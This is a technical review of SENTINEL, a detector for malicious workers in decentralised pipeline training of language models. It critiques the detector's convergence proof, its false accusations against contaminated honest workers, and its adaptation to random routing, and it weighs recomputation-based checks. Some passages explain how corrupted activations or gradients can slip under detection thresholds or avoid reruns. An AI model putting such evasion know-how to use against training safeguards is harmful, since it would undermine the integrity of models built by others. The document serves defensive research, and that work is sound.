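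Here *b* is a number of workers and ε is the allowed chance of failure. The right-hand side is about −13 for the main grid of 16 stages and 8 replicas when ε is 5%. The condition therefore gives no guarantee for that grid, however few attackers there are. With 16 replicas of each stage, it allows 19 malicious workers out of 256.

The bound is cautious, so every stage can still have an honest majority when the bound is not met. Still, if 24 of the 128 workers are malicious and are assigned to stages at random, there is roughly an even chance that at least one stage has four or more malicious workers out of eight, and so no honest majority. The experiments avoided this problem by assigning a fixed share of malicious workers to each attacked stage.

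Even when every stage has an honest majority, most workers may receive corrupted inputs. The earlier calculation for Krum and Bulyan applies here too. For example, if 37.5% of the workers at each stage attack independently and their corruption persists, 39% of the pipes are clean after two attacked stages and 24% after three. At the next stage, five of the eight workers may be honest, but most of those five receive corrupted inputs.

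A small number of attackers can have the same effect if they are in different pipes. If six attackers are each equally likely to be in any of eight pipes, the expected number of contaminated pipes is

8 × (1 − (7/8)⁶) = 4.4

This illustration is close to the main SENTINEL experiments, in which randomly selected workers began attacking six at a time. Six workers are fewer than 5% of the grid, but if nobody stopped them, their corruption would reach more than half of the final-stage workers on average. The true average would be slightly higher, because two attackers at the same stage can't share a pipe.

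The signals at a stage can shift naturally as the model learns, and honest workers would then fail the test together. If more than half of the workers at a stage fail at once, SENTINEL's verifier therefore treats the change as natural. It clears the taint marks it has just made at that stage and includes the new signals in the reference average. This rule assumes that attackers are a minority and so cannot cause a majority of flags.

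That reasoning fails when workers are contaminated. If earlier verifiers miss the attackers, five of the eight signals at a late stage can be corrupt even though no worker at that stage is malicious. The verifier would treat this as a natural shift and start learning from the corrupted signals. The rule might also fail to protect the five honest workers. In the published pseudocode, the verifier adds to each worker's count of flags and bans any worker that has reached the limit before it checks whether more than half have failed. The pseudocode never reverses the added flags or the bans.

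Attacks by many workers at once seem to cause more false accusations. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested a setup in which 37.5% of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious. The detector stayed effective when up to 60% of those malicious workers attacked together, but false positives rose significantly above that level. Widespread contamination would produce this pattern, but so would corrupted reference averages, and the experiment does not separate the two.

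### Masking and swamping

Statisticians have long known that several outliers can distort the standard used to detect them. This can hide the outliers, which is called masking, or make a normal observation look like an outlier, which is called swamping.

Pearson and Chandra Sekar described masking in 1936, before it had that name. They examined a test that measures how many standard deviations each observation lies from the mean, with the outliers included in both the mean and the standard deviation. At a threshold that wrongly rejects one observation in every ten clean samples, the test can reject at most one observation from a sample of ten or fewer, and at most two from a sample of fewer than 22.

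To apply their result to eight replicas, suppose seven send 0 and one sends 100. The 100 is 2.65 standard deviations from the mean, above the threshold of 2.17, so the test rejects it. If two replicas send 100, each 100 is only 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, and the test rejects neither. Replacing 100 with a million makes no difference, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance from the mean.

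SENTINEL is less vulnerable to this than a test on eight signals would be. The median and quartiles change little when a few values are extreme, and the verifier calculates them from hundreds of distances it has already accepted. The reference average is more vulnerable because it is a mean, so every corrupted signal the verifier accepts pulls the average away from the honest signals.

For example, if three honest workers keep sending 10, five contaminated workers keep sending 14 and the verifier accepts all eight signals, the average settles at 12.5. The clean signals are then 2.5 from the average and the corrupted ones only 1.5, so the corrupted signals are masked and the clean ones are at risk of being swamped.

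A better average can help. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) illustrates this with 200 simulated cases, 20 of them outliers. The outliers pulled an ordinary regression towards themselves, which hid some of them and made many clean cases look abnormal. A robust regression, designed to limit the influence of outliers, identified all 20 and cleared almost all the clean cases.

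Removing the corrupted signals from the verifier's average would not clear a contaminated worker. *Outliagnostics* (2019) defines a swamped observation as one that stops looking like an outlier once the outlier that caused the effect is deleted. A clean signal of 10 meets that definition because it looks normal again when the verifier removes the corrupted signals from its average. In the toy pipeline, worker 3's output of 3.5 does not meet it, because the output is still 0.5 too high even if the verifier deletes worker 2's corrupted signal and has a perfect reference average of 3.

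## What the convergence proof covers

Dolatabadi and colleagues support their detector with a theorem about where training ends up if the verifiers miss some attackers. It requires fewer than half of the workers at each stage to be malicious, and a fixed threshold τ for flagging signals. Under these conditions, training converges to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, and the size of the neighbourhood is proportional to τ. A stationary point is a set of weights where the gradient of the loss is zero, which leaves training no direction to move in. In symbols,

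(1/*T*) Σ E‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖² ≤ (ℒ₀ − ℒ\*)/(α*T*) + (*C*₂ζ² + *D*σ²)/α

The left side is the expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over *T* training steps. The first term on the right shrinks as training continues. In it, ℒ₀ is the starting loss and ℒ\* is a lower bound on the loss. The second term, which does not shrink, contains the noise from using mini-batches, σ², and the largest error that undetected attackers can cause in the averaged parameter gradient, ζ. The constants α, *C*₂ and *D* depend mainly on the learning rate and the optimiser.

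A small gradient does not guarantee a good model, because the gradient also vanishes at poor local minima and on flat stretches of the loss. Dolatabadi and colleagues write that undetected attackers can only move the result a limited distance from the optimal solution, which is more than their theorem proves.

### From the threshold to the final bound

As before, if a fraction γ of the workers at a stage each shift their signal by at most ε, the reference average moves by at most γε. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that the verifier's distance is Lipschitz with constant *L*, so a change in its inputs changes the distance by at most *L* times as much. The distance can therefore change by at most *L*(1 + γ)ε. They conclude that an attacker avoids being flagged only if ε ≤ τ/(*L*(1 + γ)).

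The proof then multiplies this limit by an amplification factor *G*, which accounts for how an error in the activation affects the stage's parameter gradient, and by γ, because averaging over replicas dilutes the error. The table shows the calculation for γ = 0.25, τ = 0.3, *L* = 1 and an invented *G* of 2.

| Quantity | Claimed limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's unflagged error, ε | τ/(*L*(1 + γ)) | 0.24 |
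| Shift of the reference average | γε | 0.06 |
| Error in the averaged parameter gradient, ζ | γ*G*ε | 0.12 |

For plain stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate, the best choice of the proof's free constants makes *C*₂/α about 1. Ignoring mini-batch noise, the theorem guarantees progress only until the gradient shrinks to about the size of the attackers' error, which is 0.12 in the example. With no attackers, the bound reduces to the standard one for stochastic gradient descent.

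More training does not remove the attackers' term, because an attacker has no reason to send smaller errors in a longer run. By contrast, *FRESCO* (Lee and Lee, 2026) proves a bound for pipelines in which workers update their weights while earlier mini-batches are still in progress. These updates disturb the activations, but that part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*T* because the disturbance comes from training's own steps, which Lee and Lee make smaller in longer runs.

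### Small errors pass, but large ones can pass too

The Lipschitz condition shows that a small enough error changes the distance too little to trigger a flag. The theorem needs the converse, that every error which avoids a flag is small. In the derivation, Dolatabadi and colleagues write that an attacker can remain undetected "provided" the error is within the limit. They change this to "only if" in the next paragraph, and the final theorem relies on the stronger version.

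The stronger version would make the attacker's supposed limit depend on an arbitrary choice of constant. A distance that is Lipschitz with constant 1 is also Lipschitz with constant 1,000, because the constant is only an upper bound. Putting 1,000 into the formula instead of 1 would cut the limit to a thousandth without any change to the detector. For the same reason, the paper's advice that a detector with a larger *L* leaves attackers less room does not follow.

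An error that passes the check can be much larger than the formula's limit. The earlier threshold example accepted distances from 0.7 to 1.3, around a median of 1.0. Suppose the signal is a single number, the reference average is 10, and an honest worker would send 9. If an attacker sends 11.3 instead, the value passes because its distance from the average is 1.3. Its error is 2.3, while the formula gives a limit of 0.24.

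Some distances do not limit the size of an attacker's signal. The normalised Euclidean distance, for example, does not change when an attacker multiplies its signal by a million. The theorem also does not cover the sign-flip ratio, one of SENTINEL's four distances, because the ratio is not Lipschitz. A number that moves from 0.001 to −0.001 changes the ratio as much as one that moves from 5 to −5.

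The mean absolute difference could repair this step. An unflagged signal lies within the median distance plus τ of the average, and the honest signal lies at its own distance from the average, so the error is at most the sum of these distances. In the example that is 1.3 + 1.0 = 2.3, which is the error the attacker achieved. But this limit does not go to zero with τ. It would still be 2.0 at τ = 0, because honest signals differ from the average and an attacker's signal can differ by a similar amount without being flagged.

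Proofs for data-parallel training have a similar error floor. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026), the remaining error depends on the share of attackers and on how much honest workers' data differ. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) explains why no method can avoid such an error. The proof constructs two training problems that have different solutions but the same robust average of the workers' answers. Any method that receives only this average must return the same weights for both problems, so it is wrong on at least one. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) derives a tight lower bound from a case with two honest workers whose loss functions differ.

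Dolatabadi and colleagues reply that these results concern parameter gradients and are not directly comparable with theirs. This is a fair objection to comparing the numbers, but both settings involve the same difficulty of telling an attack from honest variation, and their bound contains no term for it.

### From a wrong activation to a wrong gradient

The amplification factor for stage *s* is

*G* = *L*θ × (gain of stage *s* + 1) × … × (gain of the last stage)

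where *L*θ is the most that the stage's output can change per unit change in its weights. The gains are the ones that limit how an error grows on its way forward.

An activation gradient is a first derivative of the loss, so how it changes depends on second derivatives. Dolatabadi and colleagues instead assume that an error δ in the activation changes the returning gradient by δ times the first derivatives of the later stages. That product gives the change in the last stage's output rather than the change in the gradient.

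The toy pipeline shows the difference if worker 3's weight is 1 instead of 0.5. Worker 2 receives 2 from worker 1, and the correct answer is still 5.

| Worker 2 sends | Prediction | Error | Activation gradient returned | Worker 2's parameter gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (correct) | 12 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 7 (corrupted) | 14 | 9 | 18 | 36 |

The parameter gradient changes by 8, but the formula for *G* gives 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, so the supposed upper limit is half the true change. The limit is still too low for smaller errors, because it shrinks in proportion to the true change. *G* counts the later stages' gains only once, although they apply in both the forward and backward passes. With worker 3's original weight of 0.5, the later gains multiply to 1, so the mistake has no effect.

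Research on activation compression, which deliberately introduces small errors to save bandwidth, handles this step differently. *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Compression with Guarantees* (2022) bounds the gradient error using a constant for how quickly the gradient can change, which is the second-derivative information missing from *G*. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *Clapping* that this proof assumes errors do not accumulate when the pipeline has many workers, which they say is generally untrue. Their own analysis tracks how compression errors build up with depth. A sound version of SENTINEL's lemma would probably need both a bound on how quickly the gradient can change and an analysis of how errors build up with depth.

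*G* limits the gradient error only at the attacker's own stage, but a corrupted activation changes the parameter gradients of every stage in the pipeline. The convergence theorem needs a limit on the combined error in all of these gradients, and the proof uses the single-stage limit instead.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also infer from *G* that earlier stages usually amplify errors more and deserve closer monitoring. The next table gives the product of the later stages' gains in a 16-stage pipeline, assuming every stage has the same gain.

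| Attacker's stage | Gain 0.9 | Gain 1 | Gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1 | 3.80 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1 | 2.14 |
| 14 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.21 |

The inference holds only in the last column. Residual connections probably make worst-case gains exceed 1, which would give early stages a higher upper bound on error growth, but that doesn't show that typical errors grow more there.

The ceiling can also be too high to be useful. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports on transformers trained with a guaranteed ceiling on the gain of the whole network. With a ceiling below 10, a 145-million-parameter model predicted 21% of tokens correctly. Matching the 39.4% of an ordinary baseline required a ceiling of 10²⁶⁴. The true gain may be far smaller, but a convergence bound containing a number that large would not rule anything out.

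### The momentum condition

The last part of the proof covers momentum, an optimiser setting that carries over a share β of the previous update. This β is separate from the one in the verifier's reference average. Dolatabadi and colleagues track the loss plus a multiple of the squared momentum and show that this total tends to fall as long as the gradient is large compared with the errors. This requires constants that make α positive and another coefficient, *C*₁, negative.

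No such constants exist at the common setting β = 0.9. One of the free constants, ε₁, would have to be above 2.25 to make α positive and below 1.06 to make *C*₁ negative. The two conditions can both hold only for β below 1/√5, or about 0.45, but the theorem is stated for every β from 0 up to 1. Other proofs establish convergence with higher momentum, so this looks like a fault in the chosen inequalities that a better derivation could fix. Even a corrected theorem would not describe the experiments exactly, because they used a different optimiser (AdamW) and thresholds that change during training.

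The experiments support the theorem's conclusion better than the proof does. Across more than 75 attack setups, the verifiers generally caught the attacks that did the most damage when no detector was used. On one text collection, they missed every worker that reversed all or a random share of the signs in its activation gradients, but the loss rose only from 3.82 to at most 3.99.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew how the detector worked. It kept its own moving average and sent signals that drifted from that average towards a chosen target. The verifiers caught every such worker, so the test doesn't measure how much damage errors just inside the thresholds could do. A theorem about all undetected attacks would have to cover those errors.

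### When random assignment gives an honest majority

A separate lemma gives the earlier condition for random assignment to leave every stage with an honest majority. With *b* malicious workers in a grid of *p* stages and *d* replicas of each, the proof assumes that each worker is malicious with probability *q* = *b*/(*dp*), independently of the others. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its mean. It implies that the chance of a given stage losing its honest majority is at most exp(−2*d*(½ − *q*)²). Multiplying this bound by *p* bounds the chance that any stage loses its majority, and solving for *b* gives the condition.

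The table gives the resulting limits for a pipeline of 16 stages if the operator accepts a 5% chance of failure.

| Replicas per stage | Workers in total | Malicious workers allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | No guarantee (formula gives −13) | – |
| 12 | 192 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 256 | 19 | 7% |
| 40 | 640 | 148 | 23% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 528 | 33% |

This lemma is sound, but it is of little use for small grids. Most of the experiments used malicious shares of 25% and 37.5%, which the lemma covers only with 47 and 185 replicas per stage, respectively, while most experiments had 8.

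Much of the shortfall comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Counting the possible random assignments directly shows that the main grid of 128 workers can include up to 12 malicious ones and still have an honest majority at every stage with at least 95% probability. That is about 9% of the workers, well below the share of malicious workers in the experiments.

### No limit on false accusations

The proof does not limit how many honest workers the verifiers flag. The bound is best when τ = 0, because ζ is then also zero, but a verifier with that threshold would flag almost every signal, honest or not. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds may cause more false positives and slow training by excluding workers unnecessarily, but their theorem has no term for these effects.

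Besides contaminated workers, the theorem omits the effects of flagging a worker. SENTINEL's verifiers replace the affected pipe's activation gradients with an average of past ones, which introduces its own error even when the accusation is false. Bans also leave fewer replicas to average over, so mini-batch noise increases, but σ² in the bound stays fixed.

The Lipschitz inequality could supply part of the missing guarantee if it were applied to contaminated workers, which would again require γ to include them. In its valid direction, the inequality shows which errors are too small to trigger a flag. In the earlier example, an honest worker whose clean signal lies at the median distance won't be flagged as long as the error in its output stays below 0.24. If an attacker introduces an error of 0.1 that grows by at most 10% per stage, such workers are safe for the next nine stages. The inequality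 doesn't guarantee safety beyond that point, or for workers whose clean signals already lie near the edge of the accepted range.

False accusations can break the theorem's assumption that each stage has an honest majority. Suppose two of a stage's eight replicas are malicious and go undetected, while the verifier bans four honest replicas that received corrupted inputs. Two of the four remaining replicas are then malicious, so honest replicas are no longer a majority.

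## What changes when each mini-batch takes a random path

So far, each pipe has consisted of the same workers for every mini-batch. This arrangement, called a fixed mesh, works badly with volunteers' machines because one slow or disconnected worker holds up its whole pipe. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with random routing, which chooses a worker afresh at each stage for each mini-batch. One undetected attacker can then send corrupted input to every honest worker in the next stage, but the changing routes make it easier to identify the attacker.

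### How a trainer picks the next worker

In SWARM, trainers do the routing. A trainer collects the activation from each stage and passes it to a worker in the next, then sends the activation gradients back through the stages in reverse order. Many trainers work at once, each with its own data.

For each stage, a trainer tracks the total processing time each worker has used and picks the worker with the lowest total. A worker that takes half as long as another therefore gets twice as many mini-batches. If a worker fails or doesn't respond, the trainer bans it until it announces itself again, which workers do every few minutes. SWARM's trainers don't check whether the workers' answers are correct.

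With eight equally fast workers in a stage, each receives about one mini-batch in eight. The choice is not strictly random, because if response times were exactly equal, a trainer would go through each stage's workers in a fixed order and the same workers would always share a path. Ordinary variation in response times prevents this.

Choosing workers by speed can help an attacker. A worker that sends random numbers without running its layers can respond sooner than honest workers, so trainers will send it more mini-batches. If it responded ten times as fast as each of seven honest workers, it would get 10/17, or 59%, of the stage's mini-batches. Network delay would reduce this advantage.

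The backward pass can also spread the corruption further. Dolatabadi and colleagues explain that trainers store what the backward pass needs, so they can route it through different workers from those that handled the forward pass. One corrupted activation from stage 5 of 16 could reach 11 workers in the forward pass and 16 others in the backward pass, compared with 15 in total in a fixed pipeline.

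### From one accused pipe to a whole stage

When Dolatabadi and colleagues adapted SENTINEL to SWARM, with the trainers acting as verifiers, they noticed that random routing creates a new danger. On a fixed mesh, they argue, the cascading effect can at worst make verifiers wrongly flag every worker in one pipe. Under random routing, an undetected attacker's output eventually reaches every worker in the next stage, so the trainers may flag them all.

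Random routing spreads corrupted inputs across more workers without raising their average share. Suppose one of eight equally fast workers at stage 5 is malicious and undetected. An eighth of the inputs to stage 6 are corrupted whether the routing is fixed or random. A fixed mesh sends all of them to one stage-6 worker, while random routing divides them evenly among all eight. The false-positive rate per signal can be the same in both cases, but under random routing eight workers collect flags instead of one.

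The way trainers count flags can turn this into mass bans. Each trainer sees only part of a worker's output, so the trainers pool their flags in a distributed hash table, a record stored across many machines. Each flag adds one to the worker's total, and the trainer whose flag brings the total to the limit bans the worker. Pooling catches attackers sooner, but it also adds up an honest worker's flags from every trainer.

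Suppose the attacker's error passes the test at stage 5 but then grows enough that trainers flag the stage-6 worker every time. Each stage-6 worker is flagged in one mini-batch out of eight, so it reaches the limit of five flags after about 40 mini-batches. The rule that cancels a flag after 100 clean results in a row would almost never apply, because the chance that 100 mini-batches all avoid the attacker is 0.875¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in a million.

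In the distributed SENTINEL run, each step (one update of the weights) used 512 text sequences in mini-batches of four, so each stage processed 128 mini-batches per step and each worker about 16. A worker would therefore handle 40 mini-batches in about two and a half steps. In that time the attacker would also send out 40 corrupted activations, enough to ban all eight stage-6 workers at five flags each. SWARM cannot continue training if a stage has no workers left.

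SENTINEL's rule for natural shifts would probably not prevent this, because it applies only when more than half of a stage's workers fail at once. Here only about one signal in eight is bad at any time, and a trainer tests signals one by one.

Another problem is that the published pseudocode for SWARM tests the activation after every stage and reports each failure separately, without a taint mark to keep later workers from being blamed. One corrupted activation from stage 5 could therefore add a flag to each of 11 honest workers. This would be easy to fix, because the trainer follows its mini-batch through every stage and could keep the mark itself. Dolatabadi and colleagues mention tainted gradients in their description, so their code may already do this.

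### Thirty-two reference averages

In SWARM, each trainer keeps its own reference average for every stage and updates it with one signal at a time, not the mean of eight signals. If β is 0.9, an accepted signal with an error of ε moves the trainer's average by 10% of ε, compared with 1.25% on the fixed mesh.

The trainers' averages are also noisier than the fixed mesh's. If signals are independent, a trainer's average varies as much as a plain mean of 19 signals, and the fixed mesh's average varies as much as a plain mean of 152, so the typical random error is about 2.8 times as large for a trainer.

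An undetected attacker soon affects every trainer. In the distributed run, 32 trainers shared 128 mini-batches per step, or four each. If one of eight workers is an attacker, a given trainer has a 0.875⁴⁰ chance, or about 0.5%, of avoiding it for ten steps.

Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that corrupted averages could make the trainers flag every honest worker in a stage. A single attacker is unlikely to cause this through the averages alone. If it handles an eighth of the mini-batches and the trainers accept all its signals, their averages shift by about ε/8. The attacker's signals still differ from those averages by 7ε/8, so a test strict enough to reject clean signals would usually reject the attacker's too. Several undetected attackers could shift the averages much further. With only one, the bigger danger is the corrupted input that reaches every worker in the next stage.

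The fixed mesh is not as safe as the comparison suggests, either, because swamping can lead to false accusations in its clean pipes too.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also checked whether the 32 trainers' averages drifted apart, since a worker might then pass one trainer's test and fail another's. The spread between trainers shrank for activations. For activation gradients it grew but stayed around 10⁻⁷, which they considered very close to zero. That number is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the gradients, which are also tiny. Close agreement doesn't show that the averages are uncorrupted, because trainers that all use the same undetected attacker would have similar errors.

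### Zeros in place of averaged gradients

In SWARM, Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced tainted activation gradients with zeros instead of an average of past ones, and found that this made training more stable. A worker that receives a zero activation gradient computes a zero parameter gradient, so the mini-batch does not change that worker's weights.

On a fixed mesh, zeros would stop the affected pipe from contributing to training. With random routing, the same workers also process clean mini-batches before the next update, so they lose only part of their contribution. If 16 of a stage's 128 mini-batches are zeroed but still count in the average, the stage's parameter gradient is about an eighth smaller.

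Dolatabadi and colleagues did not publish a comparison of the two replacements. Zeros may work better because an average of past gradients comes from different text, and the worker combines it with an input that may be corrupted. But zeros are easy to recognise, and the original design used averages partly to keep workers from noticing the change. An attacker that starts receiving zeros could stop attacking before its fifth flag.

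### The run with 128 workers

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the adapted detector on 128 separate machines in Amazon's cloud, with eight workers at each of 16 stages. The 32 trainers ran on four more machines and synchronised their averages once, at the end of the warm-up. Three workers at each attacked stage were malicious. Workers compressed their signals to 4% of the original size, and the trainers tested the compressed versions. To save money, the researchers ran the test for 2,500 steps, half the usual length.

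In one test, attackers corrupted only activation gradients and started independently at random times. In the other, they corrupted either activations or activation gradients, and 15% of the malicious workers acted together. The attacks disrupted training without a detector, but training continued without diverging when the trainers used SENTINEL.

The table also includes a test on a fixed mesh with the same model, text collection, compression and number of sequences per update. The worker counts are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with 36 malicious workers in each test.

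| Attacks | Routing | Precision | Recall | Attackers caught | Honest workers accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gradients only | Random | 100% | 75.0% | 27 | 0 |
| Both signals | Random | 100% | 66.7% | 24 | 0 |
| Both signals | Fixed | 97.0% | 88.9% | 32 | 1 |

The trainers accused no honest workers, even though they missed nine attackers in one test and 12 in the other. If those 12 were all at different stages, about 80% of mini-batches would have passed through at least one of them. If this corruption had regularly made honest workers in late stages fail, they would quickly have collected five flags. The errors from the missed attackers probably stayed small, which fits Dolatabadi and colleagues' explanation that these attacks were too weak to disrupt training.

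Weak attacks can still harm training. In a separate fixed-mesh test with compression, SENTINEL missed every worker that added random noise to its activations. The final validation loss was 4.32, compared with 4.25 to 4.30 in the other tests in that series.

The results also depended on carefully calibrated thresholds, which Dolatabadi and colleagues say they needed to remove "abundant false positives". They do not report how many there were before calibration. They also give no false-positive rate per signal for the final runs, so honest workers may have been flagged without reaching the limit. The comparison with the fixed mesh is only rough, because that test was longer and used a different mixture of attacks.

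### Comparing flag rates between workers

On a fixed mesh, worker A6 receives every activation that A5 sends. If A5 is malicious and both workers fail every test, their flag rates are identical. Under random routing, A5 is abnormal in every mini-batch it handles, but an honest stage-6 worker is abnormal in only about one in eight. The one-in-eight estimate is reasonable for the distributed run because the workers in nearly all the middle stages had the same type of graphics card.

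An honest stage-6 worker would have a (1/8)⁵ chance, or about 3 in 100,000, of receiving corrupted input in each of five given mini-batches. Over 40 mini-batches, it would receive five corrupted inputs on average. A worker with five flags from five mini-batches is therefore much more suspicious than one with five flags from 40, although both have the same total in SENTINEL's counter.

Trainers should divide each worker's flags by the number of mini-batches it handled, then compare the rates of workers in the same stage. Random routing gives those workers roughly equal shares of corrupted input, so a worker flagged at a much higher rate than the rest is probably at fault. If they are all flagged at similar rates, the cause is more likely to be an earlier worker or a natural shift in the signals.

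This comparison still won't identify an attacker that passes its own test. To find one, trainers need to check which workers handled each flagged mini-batch at earlier stages. The table shows the expected rates when one attacker at stage 5 always passes its test and its corruption always leads to a flag at stage 6.

| Worker | Its own flag rate | Share of its mini-batches flagged at stage 6 |
|---|---|---|
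| Attacker at stage 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Honest workers at stage 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Workers at stages 1 to 4 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Workers at stage 6 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The attacker has no flags of its own, but every mini-batch it handled is flagged one stage later. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method, CLASP, which uses the final loss instead of flags. CLASP records each sample's path and looks for workers that consistently appear on paths with high losses. In a simulation of five layers with five workers each, the attackers stood out. Honest workers in an attacker's layer looked better than average, because any sample they handled had avoided that attacker. The stage-5 rows of the table show the same effect. The first release of IOTA did not include CLASP.

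Engineers can also change the groups deliberately. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a method for finding faulty machines in a data centre by running the same job twice with different groupings. With machines numbered 0 to 15, for example, the first run might show a fault in the group of machines 12 to 15, and the second in the group of machines 1, 5, 9 and 13. Only machine 13 belongs to both. ByteDance needed the method for only 1.23% of failures. An attacker could evade this method by behaving honestly during the reruns, whereas random routing keeps changing the groups during training.

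Flag rates become less informative as the number of attackers grows. Six undetected attackers at different earlier stages are enough to make an honest worker fail more than half its tests. An attacker could also corrupt only one mini-batch in eight to look like a contaminated worker. This would reduce the damage, and the attacker would still stand out if the other workers in its stage received clean input.

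Uneven routing could mislead the comparison too. Ryabinin and colleagues found that trainers send more work to nearby machines because those machines respond sooner. An honest worker in the same data centre as an attacker may therefore receive more corrupted input than others in its stage. Trainers could allow for this by comparing workers only on mini-batches that came from the same worker in the previous stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave the interaction between random routing and the cascading effect to future work, and do not test a rule based on flag rates.

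## Checking each worker's output against its input

Flag rates and routing records are evidence of which worker is at fault, but not proof. A checker with a copy of a worker's stage can run it on the input the worker received and compare the result with what the worker sent. The table shows this check for the toy pipeline's worker 3, which multiplies its input by 0.5.

| Worker 3 | Received | Sent | Recomputed | Result |
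|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, clean input | 6 | 3 | 3 | Match |
| Honest, corrupted input | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Match |
| Malicious, clean input | 6 | 3.5 | 3 | Mismatch |

A SENTINEL verifier would treat the last two workers alike, but recomputation clears the honest one because 3.5 is the right answer for an input of 7. With recomputation, *b* equals *a* in the earlier formula for the false-positive rate, so the rate stays at *a* no matter how many inputs are corrupted. If *a* is 1%, the false-positive rate in the earlier illustration would fall from 23.25% to 1%.

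The same check works in the backward pass if the checker also has the activation gradient that the worker received. It would catch the sign-reversed activation gradients that SENTINEL missed, because it can detect a wrong answer even when that answer looks normal for the stage.

### What the checker needs

The checker needs a trustworthy record of the input. Suppose a malicious worker 3 receives 6, sends 3.5 and later claims it received 7. Its arithmetic looks correct, and the blame shifts to worker 2. If verifiers or SWARM's trainers carry every signal, they can keep the record themselves. If workers send signals directly to one another, the sender and receiver could each sign a hash of every message. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, so neither worker could later swap the message for another.

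The checker also needs the weights that the worker used for that mini-batch. In the textbook setup, any other replica of the stage has them and could do the check. In Agora, the replicas' weights drift apart, so a checker would need a copy of that worker's weights or have to accept larger differences between its output and the worker's.

Two honest machines given the same input and weights may get slightly different results, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different graphics cards add the terms of a matrix multiplication in different orders. The checker therefore has to tolerate small differences, and larger ones at lower precision. A single rounding changes a 32-bit number by at most about 0.000006%, and a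 number in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, by at most about 0.4%.

An attacker can hide an error within this tolerance, but the tolerance only has to cover rounding, whereas SENTINEL's thresholds also have to cover differences between pieces of text. A corrupted input can also make an honest worker's calculation overflow. The output may then contain the special value "not a number", which standard floating-point arithmetic treats as unequal to itself. A comparison that doesn't account for this would report a mismatch even though both machines did the same calculation.

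### Having each stage repeat the previous one

Lu and colleagues proposed recomputation for pipelines in 2024, in the same paper as their attacks. In their design, each machine holds its own layers and a copy of the previous stage's layers. It receives the previous stage's output and the input that supposedly produced it, runs the copied layers on that input, and checks whether the result matches the output it received.

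A malicious worker could invent an input that fits its false output. In the toy pipeline, worker 2 multiplies by 3, so it could send 7 and claim that it received 2.33 instead of 2. Lu and colleagues prevent this with a "jumping connection", through which each stage also sends its output two stages ahead. Worker 3 then has the original 2 from worker 1 and can see that worker 2's claim is false.

An alarm doesn't identify the attacker. If stage 6 raises one, stage 5 may have sent a false output, stage 6 may have raised a false alarm, or stage 4 may have sent different values to stages 5 and 6. Lu and colleagues rule out the last possibility by routing all signals through a trusted central server, so the attacker must be stage 5 or stage 6. The server skips both and sends stage 4's output directly to stage 7.

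One of the two skipped workers is usually honest, so the design still penalises an innocent worker for each attack. A malicious stage can also raise false alarms to have its honest predecessor skipped. The server could find out which worker is at fault by recomputing the disputed stage, which would take one extra stage computation per alarm.

Skipping also slows learning in a third stage. Each copy must keep the same weights as its original, and stage 5 holds the copy of stage 4. When the server skips stages 5 and 6, that copy isn't updated, so stage 4 can't update its weights either. Half of a six-stage pipeline therefore learns nothing from that mini-batch.

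Lu and colleagues claim that their method detects every attack, but they assume that only one stage is malicious. If stages 5 and 6 are both malicious and cooperate, stage 6 can choose not to report stage 5's false output. With the share of attackers used in SENTINEL's mixed-attack experiments, a false output sent to another attacked stage would be checked by a malicious worker 37.5% of the time.

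Lu and colleagues measured how well models trained when the server skipped suspected workers. They did not measure the detection rate, because they considered their logical argument sufficient. The table gives perplexity on OpenWebText when the attacker reversed the signs of activations.

| Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 41.4 | 3,564 | 34.9 |
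| Bloom-560M | 122.3 | 3,985 | 61.7 |
| GPT2-1.5B | 53.4 | 2,435 | 36.6 |
| Bloom-7B | 102.9 | 3,077 | 52.6 |

The defended models did better than unattacked models, and the same happened on arXiv abstracts. Lu and colleagues suspect that skipping layers reduced overfitting. If so, the results in the table combine the benefit of stopping the attack with the unrelated benefit of less overfitting. A run that skipped random stages without any attack would have separated the two.

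They also compared skipping with restarting the affected training iteration. Skipping gave a lower training loss at most iterations in their plots, which cover two of the models, OPT-350M and GPT2-1.5B.

The paper doesn't discuss rounding. Its experiments used four types of graphics card, which may round differently, so requiring exactly equal results could have flagged honest machines.

### What doing everything twice would cost

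Dolatabadi and colleagues rejected full duplication because it halves the speed of training. With 320 machines, they explain, 160 would train the model and 160 would repeat the work. They give this comparison for mixed attacks on OpenWebText:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | 100% | 100% | 6,483 |
| SENTINEL | 91.9% | 87.2% | 12,966 |

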